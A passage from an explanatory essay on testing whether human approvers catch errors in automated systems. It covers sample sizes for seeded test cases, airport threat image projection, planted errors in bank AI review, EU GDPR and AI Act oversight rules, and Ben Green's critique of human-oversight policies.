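where p is the expected catch rate, m is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. In the study of 1,053 testers described earlier, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. To estimate a rate like that to within five percentage points, an organisation needs 3.84 × 0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 0.0025, or about 180 seeded cases. A margin of ten points needs only about 45. If the organisation has no idea what rate to expect, it should assume 50%, which gives the largest number, about 385 for a margin of five points.

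An approver who catches all 60 of 60 seeded cases could still have a true miss rate of about 5%, since someone who misses one case in 20 has a 4.6% chance of catching 60 in a row. As a rule of thumb, after n cases without a miss, the miss rate could be as high as 3 ÷ n, so showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss.

Testing an approver on ten dangerous requests can reveal that the approval step hardly works, but ten is far too few to show that it works well. An approver who catches 80% of dangerous requests on average would catch three or fewer out of ten less than once in 1,000 such tests, so a result that low indicates a serious problem.

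These calculations assume that the cases are independent and resemble the real dangers. If the office plants the same customer ID column 180 times, it will learn how well the head of data spots customer IDs, but not how well they spot other dangers. Pooling results from ten approvers reaches the required number of cases faster, but the average could hide one person who catches nothing.

The data office would struggle to plant 180 dangerous requests in a year when its scanner raises only 65 flags. If it planted them all among the flagged requests, about four in five flagged requests would be dangerous. People find targets more easily when the targets are more common, so the head of data would probably do better in the test than in his normal work. Spreading 20 cases over a year among the 935 requests the scanner passes would raise the share of dangerous ones from 0.4% to about 2.5%. That is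 still a large relative increase, and his catch rate would probably fall again if the office stopped planting cases.

### Threat images at airports and planted errors in banks

Airport security has used planted cases for more than two decades. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine's software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat then sees a message that it was artificial, and one who lets the bag through sees a message that they missed it. The software records each decision, so supervisors can calculate catch rates without anyone carrying a weapon through the airport.

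In experiments by Wolfe and his co-workers, the only remedy that helped was bursts of frequent targets with feedback. The airport method is similar, although it spreads the images out, so it may keep screeners alert as well as measure their performance. It may also cause more false alarms. Authorities keep most of the catch rates secret, so outsiders can't easily check the size of the benefit.

A high score on projected images doesn't show that the whole checkpoint works. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, a tester set off an alarm, but the officer who patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. Projected images can't reveal a failed follow-up to a correct alarm because the exercise ends when the screener presses the button.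 The 70 attempts may have been unusually hard to detect, so the result is weak evidence of the average catch rate.

Screeners can also become familiar with the test images, or notice that an artificial gun lies at an odd angle in the bag, and so learn to recognise the test instead of the threat. The image library therefore has to be large and change often. Each screener also has to see many images before a personal score means much. Missing one image out of three is mostly bad luck, so it is a poor reason for a supervisor to discipline someone.

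Advisers have started to recommend planted errors to banks that use AI agents. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes the consultant Leigh Coney, who suggests occasionally inserting errors into the AI's output, tracking which ones reviewers catch and sharing the results anonymously with the team. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after checking, because high confidence with low accuracy would point to complacency. The article names no bank that does this, so there are no results to compare with the airports'. Bankers seem to recognise the problem. In a survey of 230 American bank professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer, 34% named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety, the most common answer.

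Checking can also take more time than the AI saves. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gives American Banker the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which a person then spends 11 hours verifying. A bank under pressure to show savings may cut those hours first. If it keeps planting errors as it cuts them, it can at least measure how much the catch rate falls.

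In the data office, a planted request should go through the entire chain. It needs invented customers and a dummy recipient so nobody's data leaks if everyone misses the problem. The analyst marks it "hold until the loyalty-card column is gone", and the auditor checks what arrives at the dummy address. Staff should know that the office plants requests, but not which ones. An approver who discovers a secret test may suspect every unusual request afterwards, or stop trusting the people who set it.

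### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, though it allows them in some cases, such as with the person's explicit consent. A company might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee press "approve". Under EU guidelines quoted in the *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a company cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The consultation notes that nobody has yet fully defined meaningful intervention.

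SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender then refused her one. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, the woman would have had little protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain it.

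The ruling makes it harder to treat a final signature as proof that a person made the decision. If a job centre today accepted a computer's profile in more than 99% of cases, someone could argue that the profile was the decision. But a high rate of agreement can't establish whether reviewers exercise judgement. The share of wrong scores they accept would be much better evidence.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that build high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those for recruitment, education and asylum decisions. Providers must also enable the people overseeing these systems to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the legislative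 history to explain why lawmakers chose only this one.

Their main criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong party, or on only one of the parties that should have it. Automation bias arises where people use the system, and the deployer (the organisation using it) decides how much time those people get and what happens to them if they disagree with it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, but the duty about automation bias applies only to the provider. In Poland, the provider could have told every counsellor about automation bias without changing their caseload or their fear of supervisors.

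Being aware of a bias may not reduce it. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false alarm had been told beforehand which other instruments to check. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable.

They also expect enforcement to be difficult, because for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased person would have decided. Seeded cases would partly solve this, since the organisation knows the right answer in advance. To show that the recommendation caused an error, the organisation would also have to give some reviewers the same case without the recommendation. Seeded cases work better for a file with a forbidden column than for a job application, where experts may disagree about who is the best candidate.

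Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require seeded cases. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) argues that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) finds that the Act offers limited operational guidance, and Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues have worked with a bank on a checklist to fill the gap. A checklist can establish that a company has an approval step, but someone still has to test whether that step catches errors.

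The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, though. An organisation that starts planting 90 test cases a year now would have about 180 results by the end of 2028.

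### Does requiring human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, which research suggests people mostly can't do. The rules make a flawed system look acceptable because a person has the last word. They also allow the agency and the vendor to blame that person when something goes wrong.

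Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would review the case before the agency could go ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use the system, just as OpenAI's new pause rule puts it on the people who want to continue after an alert.

The Polish case supports him in two ways. First, the government could describe a badly designed tool as advisory because staff were able to change its results. Second, outside institutions stopped the tool, not the staff. Campaigners went to court to obtain the scoring rules, the state audit office found that the system was ineffective and could discriminate, and the Constitutional Court ruled against it in 2018. The court objected mainly that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data to use. The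 government then decided to scrap the system by December 2019.

One could reply to Green that oversight often fails because of working conditions that an organisation can change. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish job centres, finds that how well staff oversee a system depends on policy, organisation, professional norms and technology, as well as the limits of human attention. A job centre could give staff more time and drop the rule that they must justify a decision only when they disagree with the system. Green could accept this and still ask for evidence that the changes raise the catch rate. The abstract of *How Context Matters* reports no test of this.

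Removing either the algorithm or the reviewer has drawbacks. Without the algorithm, people decide alone, and the Polish government introduced its tool partly because critics considered the earlier decisions arbitrary. Without the reviewer, nobody is there to notice a case the designers never thought of. In van Terheyden's case, an outside doctor with the full record corrected the error, not someone signing a batch. This suggests moving some human effort from routine signatures to appeals and random checks, although appeals help only the few people who make them.

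Green's demand for evidence before launch also has a practical limit, because a short trial with fresh, attentive staff can't show what they will catch after a year of harmless cases. An agency would have to keep testing after the system goes live. It would also need to decide before launch what result would make it stop using the system, since staff and budgets will depend on it once it is running.

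The disagreement matters most when a test goes badly. Suppose the head of data catches three of ten dangerous files that the scanner passed. Someone who blames his working conditions would give him more time and a better approval page, then test him again, while someone persuaded by Green would stop releasing files based on his approval until he passes. The data office can do both, because a research dataset can usually wait while a specialist inspects it. A hospital or a job centre may have to keep making decisions in the meantime, so it would need to arrange another check before it starts testing.
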